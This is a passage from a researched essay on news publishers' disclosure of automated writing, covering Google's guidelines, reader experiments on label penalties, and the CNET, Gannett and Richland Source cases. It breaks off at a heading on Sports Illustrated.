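Observers can also infer that publishers stayed silent because of labour relations, though publishers in the template era don't seem to have given this reason. The Tow Center's *For Journalists* summarises studies in which journalists agreed that they couldn't match software's speed and scale on routine work such as sports recaps and earnings reports. Stephen Doig, a journalism professor at Arizona State University, told Lever that he had no philosophical objection to automation if the reporter "could use the time for something more interesting". People who see a label may ask whether the reporter got that chance. A company that had cut jobs would not welcome the question, and would be unlikely to admit that it had omitted the label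 to avoid it.

Still, silence towards readers does little to prevent disputes in a newsroom, because staff usually find out what their employer is using. Silence can even cause a dispute. According to Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, unions at three McClatchy newspapers, in Miami, Sacramento and Kansas City, have filed grievances over an AI tool that turns reporters' stories into summaries and versions for particular audiences. Management calls it a "writing partner". The journalists complain that it produces stories under their bylines without disclosure or their consent.

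The value of a human-looking brand is better documented, at least for one firm. Allen wanted StatSheet's readers to think a person wrote its posts. For other publishers, the evidence is mostly commentary. A columnist in Fast Company Middle East, which itself runs AI-generated articles, argues that as machine text gets cheaper, a human name that carries real accountability becomes scarce and valuable. The columnist concludes that a named person should be accountable for the work. A less scrupulous publisher could respond to the same scarcity by putting a reporter's name on text the reporter didn't write.

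### Google's rule on automated text

Allen's clients did have reason to worry about Google's guidelines for website owners, which prohibited "automatically generated content". A site that broke the guidelines could fall in the search results or disappear from them. The definition covered any content "generated programmatically", which included stories generated from templates.

Google's examples were much narrower. Schwartz, in *Auto-Generated Content & Search Results In Our Index Violate Our Guidelines*, lists them in a report on a video by Matt Cutts, then Google's head of search spam:

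- machine translations that nobody had reviewed
- text from automated processes such as Markov chains, which pick each word according to what tends to follow the words before it
- text that software had disguised, for instance by swapping in synonyms
- text made from other sites' feeds or from search results
- pages stitched together from other pages without adding enough of value

Asked about automated pages that added no value, Cutts confirmed that Google took action against them. An earnings report built from licensed data doesn't resemble anything on the list. The definition gave publishers some reason to be nervous in 2014, but there is little sign that Google was penalising stories like theirs. In fact, the Big Ten Network had credited Narrative Science on its football stories, and its digital chief thought Google's ranking of the new material had helped to raise traffic.

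In July 2017, Bryson Meunier asked Gary Illyes, a Google employee, whether the rule covered tools that turn data into readable text. Illyes replied that Google had been thinking about the question but didn't have much to say, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Machine Generated Content For Human Consumption Against Google's Guidelines?* (2017). That same month, Google gave €706,000 to Britain's national news agency and a start-up called Urbs Media for a service that would supply local publishers with up to 30,000 data-driven stories a month, as the agency announced in *PA awarded €706,000 grant from Google* (2017). The money came from Google's fund for innovation in journalism, which had no say over search rankings, but it would have been strange for Google to pay for the stories and then push them down in its search results. Although publishers still had no written assurance in 2017,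 they had even less reason to worry than in 2014.

Language models made Google's position less clear. In October 2019 John Mueller, who answers website owners' questions for Google, said that some machine-learning programs could now write text that was "actually pretty useful", but that he wouldn't yet call it completely fine. He expected Google to revise the rule eventually to separate useful automated text from spam. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Someday Machine Written Content Will Be Okay With Google Webmaster Guidelines* (2019), Mueller imagined a time when Google's staff couldn't tell from looking at a page whether a person or a machine had written it. At that point, he said, the page would have the same value to the user and its origin wouldn't really matter. He wasn't recommending concealment, but a publisher who took him literally would have had a reason not to label automated articles,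 because a label would tell Google's staff that a machine had written them.

Mueller's answer on April 1, 2022 was much blunter. Asked how Google treated sites with AI-written content, he said it was still automatically generated and still against the guidelines. "So we would consider that to be spam," The Next Web (2022) quotes him as saying. Search Engine Land's *Google doesn’t want your AI-generated SEO spam content* cautions that Mueller's answers in these sessions concern particular situations and that people often apply them too widely. Under the milder written rule, Google might act where automated text was "intended to manipulate search rankings and not help users". Mueller wouldn't say for certain whether Google could tell AI text from human text.

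In the spring of 2022, a publisher using a language model had reason to fear labeling the text. A Google representative had called such text spam, and a label might have exposed text the company couldn't detect on its own. A publisher using templates had less to fear, because Google's written rule still depended on the purpose of the text.

On February 8, 2023, Google removed most of the doubt about whether it penalised automated text. In new guidance, Google (2023) said it rewarded quality "however it is produced" and gave sports scores and weather forecasts as examples of helpful automation. Using AI broke the rules only if the main purpose was to manipulate rankings. That April, in a review of its anti-spam work, Google (2023) called the prohibited material "spammy automatically-generated content", and the word "spammy" excludes honest template stories. Google told The Decoder, for *Google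 won't penalize AI content, introduces new AI content guidelines*, that it had already said several times that it didn't penalise AI-generated text. That is hard to reconcile with what Mueller had said ten months earlier. But since February 2023, Google's stated policy has given publishers no reason to think that admitting to automation would hurt their ranking. Outsiders can't easily check whether the ranking software always follows that policy.

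However, Google said in the guidance that naming AI as the author was "probably not the best way" to make its role clear. It recommended disclosure where readers might wonder how a piece was made, and accurate author bylines where readers would expect them. It also reminded publishers in Google News to use bylines. This reminder lends some support to Journatic founder Brian Timpone's claim that his company's stories needed names to appear in Google News, but it doesn't support the company's use of invented names.

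Google's later guidance on generative AI refers website owners to those answers, so the advice on bylines still stands. Google now suggests that sites "consider adding information" about how they used automation. It is stricter with online shops, which must label AI-generated product titles and descriptions. The main risk for a news publisher is now the policy on "scaled content abuse", which covers generating many pages that add nothing for users. Staying silent about automation doesn't protect a publisher, because mass-produced thin stories can break that policy with or without a label.

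### The cost of a label and the risk of exposure

The publisher's decision can be written as a comparison of two costs. Let c be what a label costs in a year, mainly income from readers it puts off. Let p be the chance that somebody exposes the unlabelled stories during the year, and L the loss to the publisher if that happens. The expected cost of silence is p × L, so silence pays while

c > p × L

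When c is smaller than p × L, the label is the cheaper choice. The break-even chance of exposure is c divided by L.

A hypothetical publisher runs 10,000 automated stories a year and earns $5 from each, or $50,000 in all. If a label reduces that income by 10 percent, c is $5,000. If exposure would cost $200,000 in lost readers, advertisers and staff time, the break-even chance of exposure is 5,000 / 200,000, or 2.5 percent a year. Below that, the publisher saves money by staying silent. The table gives the break-even chance for other hypothetical values.

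| Yearly cost of the label | Exposure costs $50,000 | Exposure costs $200,000 | Exposure costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (2% of income) | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $5,000 (10%) | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| $25,000 (50%) | 50% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

The bottom row roughly describes a publisher that believes Google will rank labelled stories far lower. If a label would halve the site's income, staying silent is more profitable even when the chance of exposure is one in ten. The publisher acts on the loss it expects, so a mistaken belief about Google has the same effect as a correct one.

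Small yearly risks are also easy to ignore. If the risk of exposure is 2.5 percent a year, the publisher has about a 78 percent chance of getting through ten years without exposure. A manager who expects to leave after three or four years may never give the risk much thought.

Nobody outside these companies knows the real values. Journatic's case suggests that p depends heavily on the people who do the work, since one uneasy freelancer made the story public. The company's offer of $50 to staff who reported an inquiry would have lowered p, whatever its motive. The case also suggests that L can fall mostly on the supplier. Journatic lost clients and laid off staff, while the Chicago Tribune resumed using it within five months. If publishers expect their vendor to bear most of the loss, they have less reason to label.

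The formula is too simple because it treats each year separately. A publisher that starts labelling after five silent years may prompt readers to ask about the earlier stories, causing some of the loss it was trying to avoid. Labelling from the first day carries no such risk. This may be part of why the AP, which promised its label when it announced the earnings project, found the decision fairly easy.

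A label can also bring in money or goodwill, which makes c smaller or even negative. Tow Center's *For News Organizations* suggests that transparency could become a competitive advantage if readers turn out to care about it. But experts at a workshop the centre held in 2015 agreed that most organisations were unlikely to be fully transparent voluntarily, especially "without a clear value proposition". They were discussing details of the algorithms and data, which take far more work to publish than a one-line note, but the same reasoning applies to the note.

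### Why readers did not take silence as bad news

According to a well-known argument in economics, this kind of silence shouldn't last. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, and economists call the breakdown of silence "unravelling".

Suppose five sellers have goods of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each seller knows its own quality and can reveal it for free, but can't lie. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average of 3. The sellers with a 4 and a 5 do better by revealing their quality, so they do. Buyers now know that the silent sellers have a 1, a 2 or a 3, with an average of 2, so the seller with a 3 reveals its quality too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the seller with a 2 does the same. Only the seller with a 1 is still silent, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence.

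If readers prefer stories written by people, we would expect publishers whose reporters write everything to say so, and readers to assume that the rest use software. A few writers did say so, half as a joke. Smithsonian Magazine ended its 2012 article on Narrative Science by promising that "a real live human" had written it, and Lohr had made a similar promise in the title of his column about the company the year before. But such promises never became common enough for readers to notice when one was missing.

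The argument fails at its first step if buyers don't know there is anything to reveal. The Tow Center thought that probably few people knew how large a part algorithms played in journalism. A reader who has never considered that software might write a football report doesn't wonder why it carries no label. They assume a person wrote it, which is the assumption most favourable to the publisher.

It also fails if sellers can lie. Any publisher can print "Written by a human" at no cost, and readers have no practical way to check it. An ordinary byline already implies human authorship, and Journatic's invented names show how easily a byline can be false. Since dishonest publishers can use the same label, it doesn't help readers identify the honest ones.

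Even when people know that someone is withholding information, they tend not to be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to share it with another, who then had to act. The informed players shared good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other players to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

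Newspaper readers are in a worse position than those players, who knew that there was information to withhold. Many readers didn't, and readers almost never get feedback, because nobody tells them afterwards which stories came from a program. The finding about accurate expectations fits Allen's prediction that most readers would never think about who or what had written StatSheet's stories, and he may well have been right. An article on this research at VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For automated news, that would mean first teaching readers that a program might have written the story.

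### The defence that silence deceived nobody

Publishers could answer that an unsigned automated story made no claim about its author. The Tow Center notes that leaving off the byline was "not uncommon" for wire stories as well as automated ones. This defence is fair for a short earnings report with no byline, but it doesn't apply to a publisher that put a false name on the story.

Most of Automated Insights' output wasn't news in the usual sense either. Allen told Poynter that 99 percent of it was personalised. Much of this was recaps for people who play fantasy football, managing imaginary teams of real athletes. Other stories covered neighbourhood property sales or a website's own visitor numbers. People reading a Yahoo recap about their own imaginary team could probably tell that no sportswriter had written it. But the remaining 1 percent of a billion stories is still 10 million, and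 some of those were earnings stories that news sites ran without naming Automated Insights.

Sutton asked two professors at the University of King's College in Halifax, Nova Scotia, whether publishers owed readers an explanation, and they disagreed. David Swick, who taught journalism ethics, thought publishers clearly did: "Want your readers to trust you? Tell them the truth." Tim Currie, who sat on the ethics advisory committee of the Canadian Association of Journalists, said, "I don't think ethics would require notifying a reader", though he allowed that readers might be interested to know.

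Swick also thought silence was bad business. "We're journalists, we know that stuff always comes out," he said, and he asked why anyone would buy a newspaper they didn't trust. In the formula's terms, he was claiming that both p and L are high. He offered no evidence for either, and the Tribune's return to Journatic is evidence against a high L. Sutton agreed with Swick, although he wrote that publishers weren't using the software to deceive readers.

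Currie's position is easiest to accept if readers don't care how a routine story was made. Allen's explanation assumes that they do, since a label would do no harm if they were indifferent, so publishers can't easily use both arguments. Allen argued that readers who knew would judge the stories unfairly. This has some force, because a correct earnings figure is correct however it was produced. Swick replied that a journalist who isn't sure readers would like something should tell them and "let them decide". Swick's position seems stronger where a publisher has stayed silent because it expects readers to object, while Currie's is more persuasive for an editor who never thought the matter worth mentioning.

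## 2014 to 2020: The first reader experiments find a small penalty

When Allen said in March 2014 that readers hunt for faults in automated stories, researchers had just begun to test how readers react to them. Over the next six years they ran more than a dozen experiments, mostly on sports and financial stories of the kind that template systems produce. The question for publishers was the size of the label penalty, which is the fall in trust, perceived accuracy or readership caused by saying that software wrote a text.

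### Two small studies in 2014

Christer Clerwall of Karlstad University in Sweden ran the earliest of these experiments. He gave 46 undergraduates in media and communication a recap of an American football game, written by either a journalist or software, without telling them which. According to the Tow Center, both versions were in English, which wasn't the students' first language. The students rated the recap for credibility and readability, then tried to guess who had written it, but couldn't tell. The automated version scored slightly higher on credibility and lower on readability, but with about 23 students per version, the study could reliably detect only a large difference.

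Clerwall's texts had no byline, so his study can't measure a label penalty. If anything, it suggests that readers wouldn't notice if a publisher concealed automation. News coverage concentrated on jobs, and *How readers perceive computer-generated news articles* (2014) raised the question of whether journalists should be "considering a career change just yet".

That October, van der Kaa and Krahmer (2014), in *Journalist versus news consumer*, tested the effect of the label. They showed 168 ordinary Dutch readers and 64 journalists one short story each, about a soccer match or share prices. Software had written every story. Half the versions credited the software on every page, and the other half falsely credited a journalist. The wording was otherwise identical, so only the byline could cause a difference in the ratings.

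The ordinary readers rated both versions about equally for trustworthiness and expertise. The journalists, however, rated the trustworthiness of the supposed journalist at 2.48 and of the computer at 2.00, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the computer's expertise more favorably, and several left comments such as "This is actually not bad for a computer."

In a summary for American Journalism Review, *Robot Reporters or Human Journalists* (2014), the two researchers wrote that the public trusted machine-written stories as much as those by human journalists. Their experiment couldn't show that, because it contained no stories by journalists. The byline made no detectable difference, though a sample of 168 could easily have missed a small one.

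### Separating the text from the label

If readers rate an automated story, labeled as such, lower than a reporter's bylined story, the automated story may be worse, or the label may be lowering its rating. A publisher needs to know which, because omitting the label helps only if the label lowers the rating.

Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2016), in *Readers' perception of computer-generated news*, varied the real author and the declared author independently to separate their effects. In December 2014, 986 members of a German online panel each read two stories, one about a second-division soccer match and one about a carmaker's shares. Each story had a journalist's version, taken from a popular German website, and a version written by a research institute's software. The researchers randomly chose which version of each story a participant read. They credited one story to a journalist and the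 other to an algorithm, whether or not the credit was true.

The participants rated credibility with words such as "accurate" and "fair", and readability with words such as "entertaining" and "vivid". These are the average ratings out of 5:

| Real author | Declared author | Credibility, finance | Credibility, soccer | Readability, finance | Readability, soccer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Journalist | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
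| Journalist | Software | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Software | Journalist | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Software | Software | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The design separates the effect of the writing from the effect of the label. With honest bylines, the journalist's version of the soccer story scored 3.0 on readability and the software's scored 2.1. When both carried a journalist's byline, the software's version scored 2.4, so the writing accounted for 0.6 of the 0.9-point gap, or two-thirds. The other 0.3 was the penalty for labeling the same text as automated.

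When correctly labelled, the automated finance story scored 3.7 for credibility and the journalist's 3.3. Readers found the automated text more credible whoever they thought had written it. Crediting the journalist's text to an algorithm lowered its score by 0.2, and the label made no difference to the automated text. Comparing only the correctly labelled stories is therefore even more misleading for credibility, because it might suggest that naming an algorithm in the byline increases trust.

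Graefe had reported in his guide for the Tow Center that ratings didn't depend on the declared author. The journal article reports the results more exactly. Most individual comparisons are inconclusive, but across all 1,854 ratings, labeling an article as computer-written lowered credibility ratings slightly and readability ratings somewhat more. It had no clear effect on ratings of journalistic expertise.

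The results also count against van der Kaa and Krahmer's proposal that readers expect little from a computer and are pleasantly surprised. If that were true, readers should rate a journalist's story higher when it carries a false software byline, but in the German experiment they rated it lower. Allen had predicted an effect in this direction, although nobody tested whether the readers were looking for mistakes.

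### Robot reporters and missing bylines

T. Franklin Waddell of the University of Florida found a clearer penalty. In an experiment described in the university's *People Trust Human Journalists Over Algorithms* (2018), 129 people from a crowdsourcing website read a four-paragraph story about a poll before Virginia's 2016 presidential primary. The byline was either "Kelly Richards, Reporter" or "Automated Insights, Robot Reporter". Readers who saw the robot byline found the same text less credible, less newsworthy and lower in quality. In a follow-up with 182 people, the penalty seemed to arise because readers saw the machine as less human-like and therefore less able to do a journalist's job.

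Waddell's byline may have exaggerated the effect. "Robot Reporter" is much odder than the AP's footnote, and it replaced the usual person's name. The story was also about politics, where readers may care more about who is speaking. In later work that the University of Florida summarised, he found that people rated stories credited to both a journalist and AI as the most credible and least biased. That finding would favour the AP's note on stories that mixed automated text with a reporter's work.

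Wölker and Powell (2018), in *Algorithms in the newsroom*, found no such advantage for shared credit. They recruited 300 Europeans through social media, three-quarters of them German, and showed them a report on Facebook's earnings and a recap of an American basketball game. Each participant read a journalist's versions, automated versions or a combination of the two, with accurate bylines. Participants rated the three kinds of author as similarly credible.

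A fourth group read the automated stories with no byline. Most of the other experiments compared a software byline with a journalist's, which is the choice facing a publisher willing to print a false name. Wölker and Powell's comparison of labelled and unlabelled stories comes closest to the choice between disclosing automation and staying silent. The labelled finance story scored 3.24 for credibility and the unlabelled one 3.45, while the sports scores were almost equal at 3.83 and 3.85. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only about 80 people in each group, the study can't rule out a small penalty. The finance gap is about as large as the penalties in the German experiment.

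They also asked how likely people were to choose such stories to read. The answers were low for every version, averaging between 2.0 and 2.4 out of 5, and the label made no significant difference. Readers' opinions of a story's credibility didn't predict whether they would choose it.

The publisher's reputation may affect the result. *Machine Authorship In Situ* (2018) presented stories on divisive subjects, such as refugee admission, as coming from The New York Times or Fox News. Participants trusted the Times more. Using a bot made the Times's news seem more objective, but it further lowered the perceived trustworthiness and expertise of the Fox News writer. This fits the idea that the AP could safely label its automated stories partly because of its reputation.

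### Why the pooled result looks so much larger

In 2020, Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, combined 12 experiments with 4,473 participants in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It left out Clerwall's because he hadn't reported effect sizes. To compare experiments that used different rating scales, they calculated a figure called Cohen's d:

d = (average for human-written news − average for automated news) / standard deviation

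The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A positive d means readers preferred the human-written version.

| | Credibility | Quality | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, different byline | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Different texts, honest bylines | −0.3 | −0.6 | 5.1 |

The credibility figures are for the source, meaning the supposed author. The top row isolates the label penalty, while the bottom row also includes the effect of differences in the writing. The two rows point in opposite directions for credibility and quality, as they did for credibility in the German finance story. Graefe and Bohlken therefore warn against drawing practical conclusions from the honest-byline comparisons.

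The readability figures are hard to believe. In the German experiment, the largest of the 12, the label's effect works out at a d of about 0.2, not 1.8. The standard deviation there was roughly 0.9 points, so a d of 5.1 would need a gap of about 4.6 points between the two averages, but the largest possible gap on a five-point scale is 4. Unless ratings in the other experiments were far more uniform, the calculation is probably wrong.

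One possible cause is a mix-up between standard deviations and standard errors. A standard error measures the uncertainty in an average and is much smaller than a standard deviation. The German article prints standard errors next to its averages, and with about 230 ratings per group, using them in the formula by mistake would make d about 15 times too large. Nothing in the meta-analysis confirms this. If it did happen, the 0.5 for credibility may also be too high, since the German experiment gives about 0.1.

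Later meta-analyses fit the individual studies better. Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, reviewed 30 experiments and found a small negative effect on credibility but no overall effect on how readers evaluated the news. In 2026 Kim, Lee and Park pooled 31 studies and also found a small penalty, which was larger when a person had written the text labeled as automated. The German ratings show the same pattern for credibility, though the difference there could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, publishers who label only text that software wrote would face the smaller penalty.

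So the label penalty was probably real but small, which would also explain why the early studies seemed to disagree. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, describes past findings as inconsistent in both direction and statistical significance. Small samples tend to produce such inconsistency when the true effect is slight, and differences in topic and byline wording would add to it.

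### Whether publishers had reason to worry

These experiments are a weak basis for a business decision. Most of the stories were short and routine, and sport appeared in eight of the 12 experiments that Graefe and Bohlken pooled. All the American participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The German panel was larger, but its members were better educated than the public. People who read an earnings report to rate its vividness for a study also aren't much like investors who read one for the figures.

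Some participants may not have noticed the byline, which would make the penalty look smaller than it is. Researchers can check by asking people afterwards who wrote the story. A review of nearly 20 experiments, summarised in the University of Florida's *A new study reviews experimental research on automated journalism* (2026), called for more consistent use of these checks and better justification of sample sizes. But ordinary readers overlook bylines too, so participants made to look at the label may react more strongly than typical readers.

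Robin Govik of the Swedish publisher MittMedia said that its software had produced 64,000 articles in a year, which drew three million page views from logged-in users, or about 47 per article. In a survey of MittMedia users who had read one of these articles, two-thirds hadn't noticed that a robot wrote it, according to Innovators Summit's *How automated content is revolutionising Swedish publishing*. Govik concluded that readers care about the content and not the author, but that doesn't follow, because the readers who hadn't noticed the robot couldn't have objected to it.

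Evidence from the stock market is more useful because it concerns what people did. Researchers from Stanford and the University of Washington, working with the AP, studied companies that the agency began to cover only when it automated its earnings stories. In an early version of their study, trading in these companies' shares rose by about 38 percent, according to Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016). The AP attached its footnote to these stories, so a label evidently didn't make them useless to investors. However, the researchers didn't compare labelled stories with unlabelled ones, and some investors may have read the stories in newspapers that had cut the footnote.

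By 2020, publishers had reason to expect slightly lower ratings for a labelled story, mainly for how enjoyable it was to read. They had no good evidence that labelling would lose them many readers or much money. A site that earned very little per story might still have worried about a small loss, but the experiments didn't measure income, so nobody could say whether a label would reduce yearly income by closer to 2 percent or 10. The experiments also didn't test how readers react when they discover that a publisher has hidden its automation, which publishers needed to know to weigh the risk of not labelling.

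The summary of the 2020 meta-analysis would have alarmed publishers more than the full paper. In the summary, Graefe and Bohlken report a "huge advantage" for human-written news on readability and warn that the findings may lead news organisations not to disclose automation. Later in the paper, they say that publishers may not need to worry much about credibility or quality, provided the articles are equally good. They add that readers of routine financial news want facts quickly and may not mind plain writing.

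The research can't explain why publishers first kept quiet, because Narrative Science already had unnamed clients in 2011, three years before Clerwall's study. In the Dutch experiment, journalists trusted the story less when its byline named a computer, but ordinary readers did not. Editors who shared the journalists' reaction may have feared disclosure because they assumed that their readers felt the same way.

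## 2017 to 2024: Local automation, then exposure at CNET and Sports Illustrated

By 2020, when Graefe and Bohlken pooled the early experiments on readers, automation had spread from earnings reports into local news. A school football game or the sale of a house interests very few people, so publishers could rarely afford to send a reporter. Software could cover thousands of such events at almost no extra cost.

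### Football scores and house sales

The Washington Post built its own template system, Heliograf, and first used it publicly at the Rio Olympics in August 2016, as Columbia Journalism Review (2016) reported. *The Washington Post rolls out automation for the Olympic Games* put the output at around 330 articles and 600 alerts, some of which went to the paper's own reporters. According to Digiday, Heliograf wrote about 850 articles in its first year, including 500 about that autumn's election. The election stories, most of which the Post wouldn't have assigned to staff, drew more than 500,000 clicks, or about 1,000 each.

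Kennedy's *Gannett's failed attempt to cover school sports with AI raises eyebrows* reports that the Post then announced Heliograf would cover every high-school football game in the Washington area each week. The press release linked to a sample story, so the Post wasn't keeping the software secret. But few parents read press releases, and a parent looking up one game would have needed a note on the story itself to know that software wrote it.

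Google's 2017 grant helped start RADAR (Reporters and Data and Robots) in Britain. Its journalists write a template around a national dataset, such as crime or hospital waiting times, and software produces a version for each local area. The service planned to produce 30,000 stories a month this way. The Swedish company United Robots sells publishers automated stories about local sport and property sales. Its customers included MittMedia, where most of the readers surveyed hadn't noticed the automation. Like the AP, RADAR and United Robots supply other publishers, so those publishers decide what to tell readers.

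Lede AI, the smallest of these projects, later caused the most trouble. Richland Source, a local news site in Mansfield, Ohio, built it with a contractor to report school sports results. Despite its name, Lede AI is a template system. It takes scores from ScoreStream, whose results often come from fans at the game, and picks sentences to suit a scenario such as a blowout or an overtime win. One story opened with the claim that a winning football team "could use an Emily Post tutorial in manners".

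Nieman Lab's *Why Richland Source built a system for automating high school sports articles* (2019) found that the automated stories carried the byline "Sports Desk" and didn't mention the software, Lede AI. When Nieman Lab raised this, the site's managers pointed to a feature about it that they had published the week before. By then Lede AI had produced more than 20,000 articles. Seven other news organisations had tested it, but Richland Source wouldn't name them.

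Richland Source also published its accounts for the 2018 football season. Its 1,866 automated stories drew 148,700 page views, about 80 each, and earned $892.20 from advertising, or 48 cents a story. If a label had put off a tenth of the readers, the site would have lost about $89 over the season. Fear of losing readers is therefore a poor explanation for the "Sports Desk" byline, although Richland Source also hoped to sell the software to other newspapers, which might have worried more. Habit seems a more likely explanation for such short, routine items.

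By September 2023 the site had changed its practice, as Jay Allred, who runs Richland Source and co-founded Lede AI, explained in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. The byline was now "Otto Newsdesk", whose profile page identified it as an AI tool, and a note below each story linked to Lede AI's website.

The AP's footnote had become vaguer by November 2023, when a basketball preview ended with a note that the agency "created this story using technology provided by Data Skrive" (Bauder, 2023, *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors*). The 2015 wording, "generated automatically", was clearer because reporters also use technology to create stories.

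### CNET's finance articles

In November 2022 CNET, an American technology news site, began publishing short explainers on personal finance, such as "What Is Compound Interest?", that it had drafted with what it called an "AI engine". CNET at first said there were about 75. In a longer note on January 25, 2023, it gave the number as 77, around 1 percent of everything the site had published in that period. It said editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts.

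CNET published automated articles under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers had to click on the byline to learn that "automation technology" had produced them, according to The Washington Post's *A news site used AI to write articles* (2023). In January 2023, a marketing executive named Gael Breton pointed out this explanation on Twitter, and Futurism, another technology site, then reported the story. CNET shortened the byline to "CNET Money" and moved the explanation to where readers could see it without clicking.

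Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor-in-chief, defended the project in a post that held up the compound-interest article as an example. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) checked that article and found three mistakes:

- It claimed that a saver who deposits $10,000 at 3 percent will "earn" $10,300 in the first year. That is the balance, 10,000 × 1.03. The saver earns $300.
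- It claimed that a $25,000 car loan at 4 percent costs a flat $1,000 a year in interest. Borrowers pay interest only on what they still owe, so the cost is below $1,000 even in the first year.
- It claimed that one-year certificates of deposit, a kind of fixed-term savings account, pay interest only once. Some pay it daily or monthly.

CNET corrected all three, along with a fourth that its own staff seem to have found, and began checking the rest.

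Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* counted corrections on 41 of the 77 articles, or 53 percent, but the number containing a false statement is probably lower. Some of the corrections dealt with vague wording, and others replaced phrases that were too close to another publication's. The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* therefore goes too far in saying that 41 articles contained incorrect information. CNET acknowledged that a "small number" required substantial correction but gave no total, as CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* pointed out.

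Guglielmo told staff on a call that month, "We didn't do it in secret. We did it quietly," according to The Verge's *CNET pauses publishing AI-written stories after disclosure controversy* (2023). She was partly right, since CNET had attached an explanation to every byline. But the word "Staff" in the byline suggested that employees had written the articles, and CNET put the explanation where few readers would look. Current and former employees told The Verge that even they sometimes couldn't tell whether software or a colleague had written a story.

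The Verge also uncovered an older practice at CNET, which published mortgage rates every morning under the name of Justin Jaffe, the managing editor of CNET Money. A former employee said the company had used Wordsmith, the software the AP used for earnings stories, for at least a year and a half, and that staff called it "Mortgotron" for its role in the mortgage stories. Guglielmo replied that the tool only inserted numbers and that other major publications did the same. If Jaffe wrote the surrounding text, his byline was as accurate as Schwencke's on the Quakebot stories, though the mortgage stories lacked Schwencke's closing line. But one source had been told that a bot effectively wrote the whole story, in which case CNET was crediting a person with software's work.

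CNET's owner, Red Ventures, earned money when readers signed up for a credit card or loan through links in its articles. The Verge cites industry estimates of about $250 per card. At that rate, four sign-ups would bring in more than Richland Source earned from 1,866 football stories. Most of those readers came from Google, so Red Ventures had far more to lose than Richland Source if Google ranked automated text lower.

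In internal messages reported by Futurism, Jake Gronsky, the company's director of search engine optimisation, complained to colleagues that CNET and its sister site Bankrate had attracted "unnecessary attention for their AI Content disclosure". He feared that Google would treat the sites more harshly as a result. In 2014, only Automated Insights, a vendor, attributed this fear to publishers. Gronsky's messages are better evidence because he worked for a publisher and was writing to colleagues.

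When Red Ventures prepared to bring the tool back, it planned to score each draft on how closely it resembled AI writing. An editor told staff the scores would help ensure that the text "is not going to get tagged as being AI content", according to MediaPost's *CNET Retools Its AI Content Process*. The plan didn't strictly contradict CNET's promise to be more open, because a publisher can label an article for readers and still want it to pass as human to a search engine, but it suggests that the promise applied only to readers.

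CNET paused the tool in January. For a while it also added a note about its use of AI to human-written articles about AI, including some from before the project began, Harrison Dupré reported in *After Scandal, CNET Adds Strange Disclaimer to Human-Written Articles About AI*. In March Guglielmo moved to a job in machine-learning strategy across Red Ventures, The Verge reported. CNET later adopted a policy of publishing no stories written completely by AI and disclosing any partial use. Its reputation was still suffering more than a year after Breton's tweet, when Wikipedia's editors lowered their rating of CNET as a reliable source, according to the OECD's *CNET Downgraded by Wikipedia After AI-Generated Content Scandal* (2024).

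### Gannett's school sports reports

Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, began using Lede AI for school sports in August 2023. The Columbus Dispatch in Ohio apparently started on August 18, and The Tennessean and The Indianapolis Star also ran the stories, according to Awful Announcing. The "LedeAI" byline made Gannett more open than Richland Source had been in 2019, but it didn't explain what the software did.

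Readers posted examples of the writing on social media, and the phrase "close encounters of the athletic kind" attracted the most ridicule. Some stories had computer code where a team's mascot name belonged, and others opened with two paragraphs that reported the same facts in slightly different words. Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) reported on August 28 that Gannett had paused the project. The company said it was "continually evaluating vendors".

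Allred told On the Media that the missing mascots and repeated openings came from bugs in code that his small team had written in a hurry for Gannett. A person had written the odd phrases, which had been in the database for years. The programme's host, Micah Loewinger, searched Richland Source and found more than 140 stories from 2023 with "close encounters of the athletic kind" or something like it. The phrases had not drawn national ridicule when they appeared in Mansfield, but Gannett published them in several large cities at once, in papers whose readers expected better.

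Kennedy thought Gannett got into trouble for doing exactly what the Post did with Heliograf. The Post's sample was dull too, but it named the player who scored first and described how. ScoreStream gave Lede AI little beyond the score, so the program filled the space with stock phrases. Allred said Richland Source's readers often asked for longer stories with players' names.

Jeff Jarvis, a writer on the media, told Bauder that Gannett might have avoided some of the bad publicity by explaining the technology and why it was using it. He may be right, since a clear explanation can make readers more patient with a new tool. But Gannett had named the software in the byline, and no explanation would have made a line of code in the first sentence acceptable. The problem was mainly poor quality, and secrecy played a much smaller part than at CNET.

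An explanation would also have been awkward for Gannett. Axios noted that the company had cut nearly half its workforce since merging with GateHouse Media in 2019. This was also the first football season since it had closed a chain of suburban papers around Columbus that had won awards for covering local sport. Gannett denied that a staff shortage had anything to do with the experiment.

Gannett's pause with Lede AI became indefinite, but by 2025 its papers near Boston were using a tool called Espresso to draft articles from community announcements, according to GBH's *Local Gannett-owned websites are using AI to help write articles* (2025). Those articles appeared under a reporter's name, though an editor at one of the papers had written a story telling readers about the tool.

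### Sports Illustrated's invented reviewers

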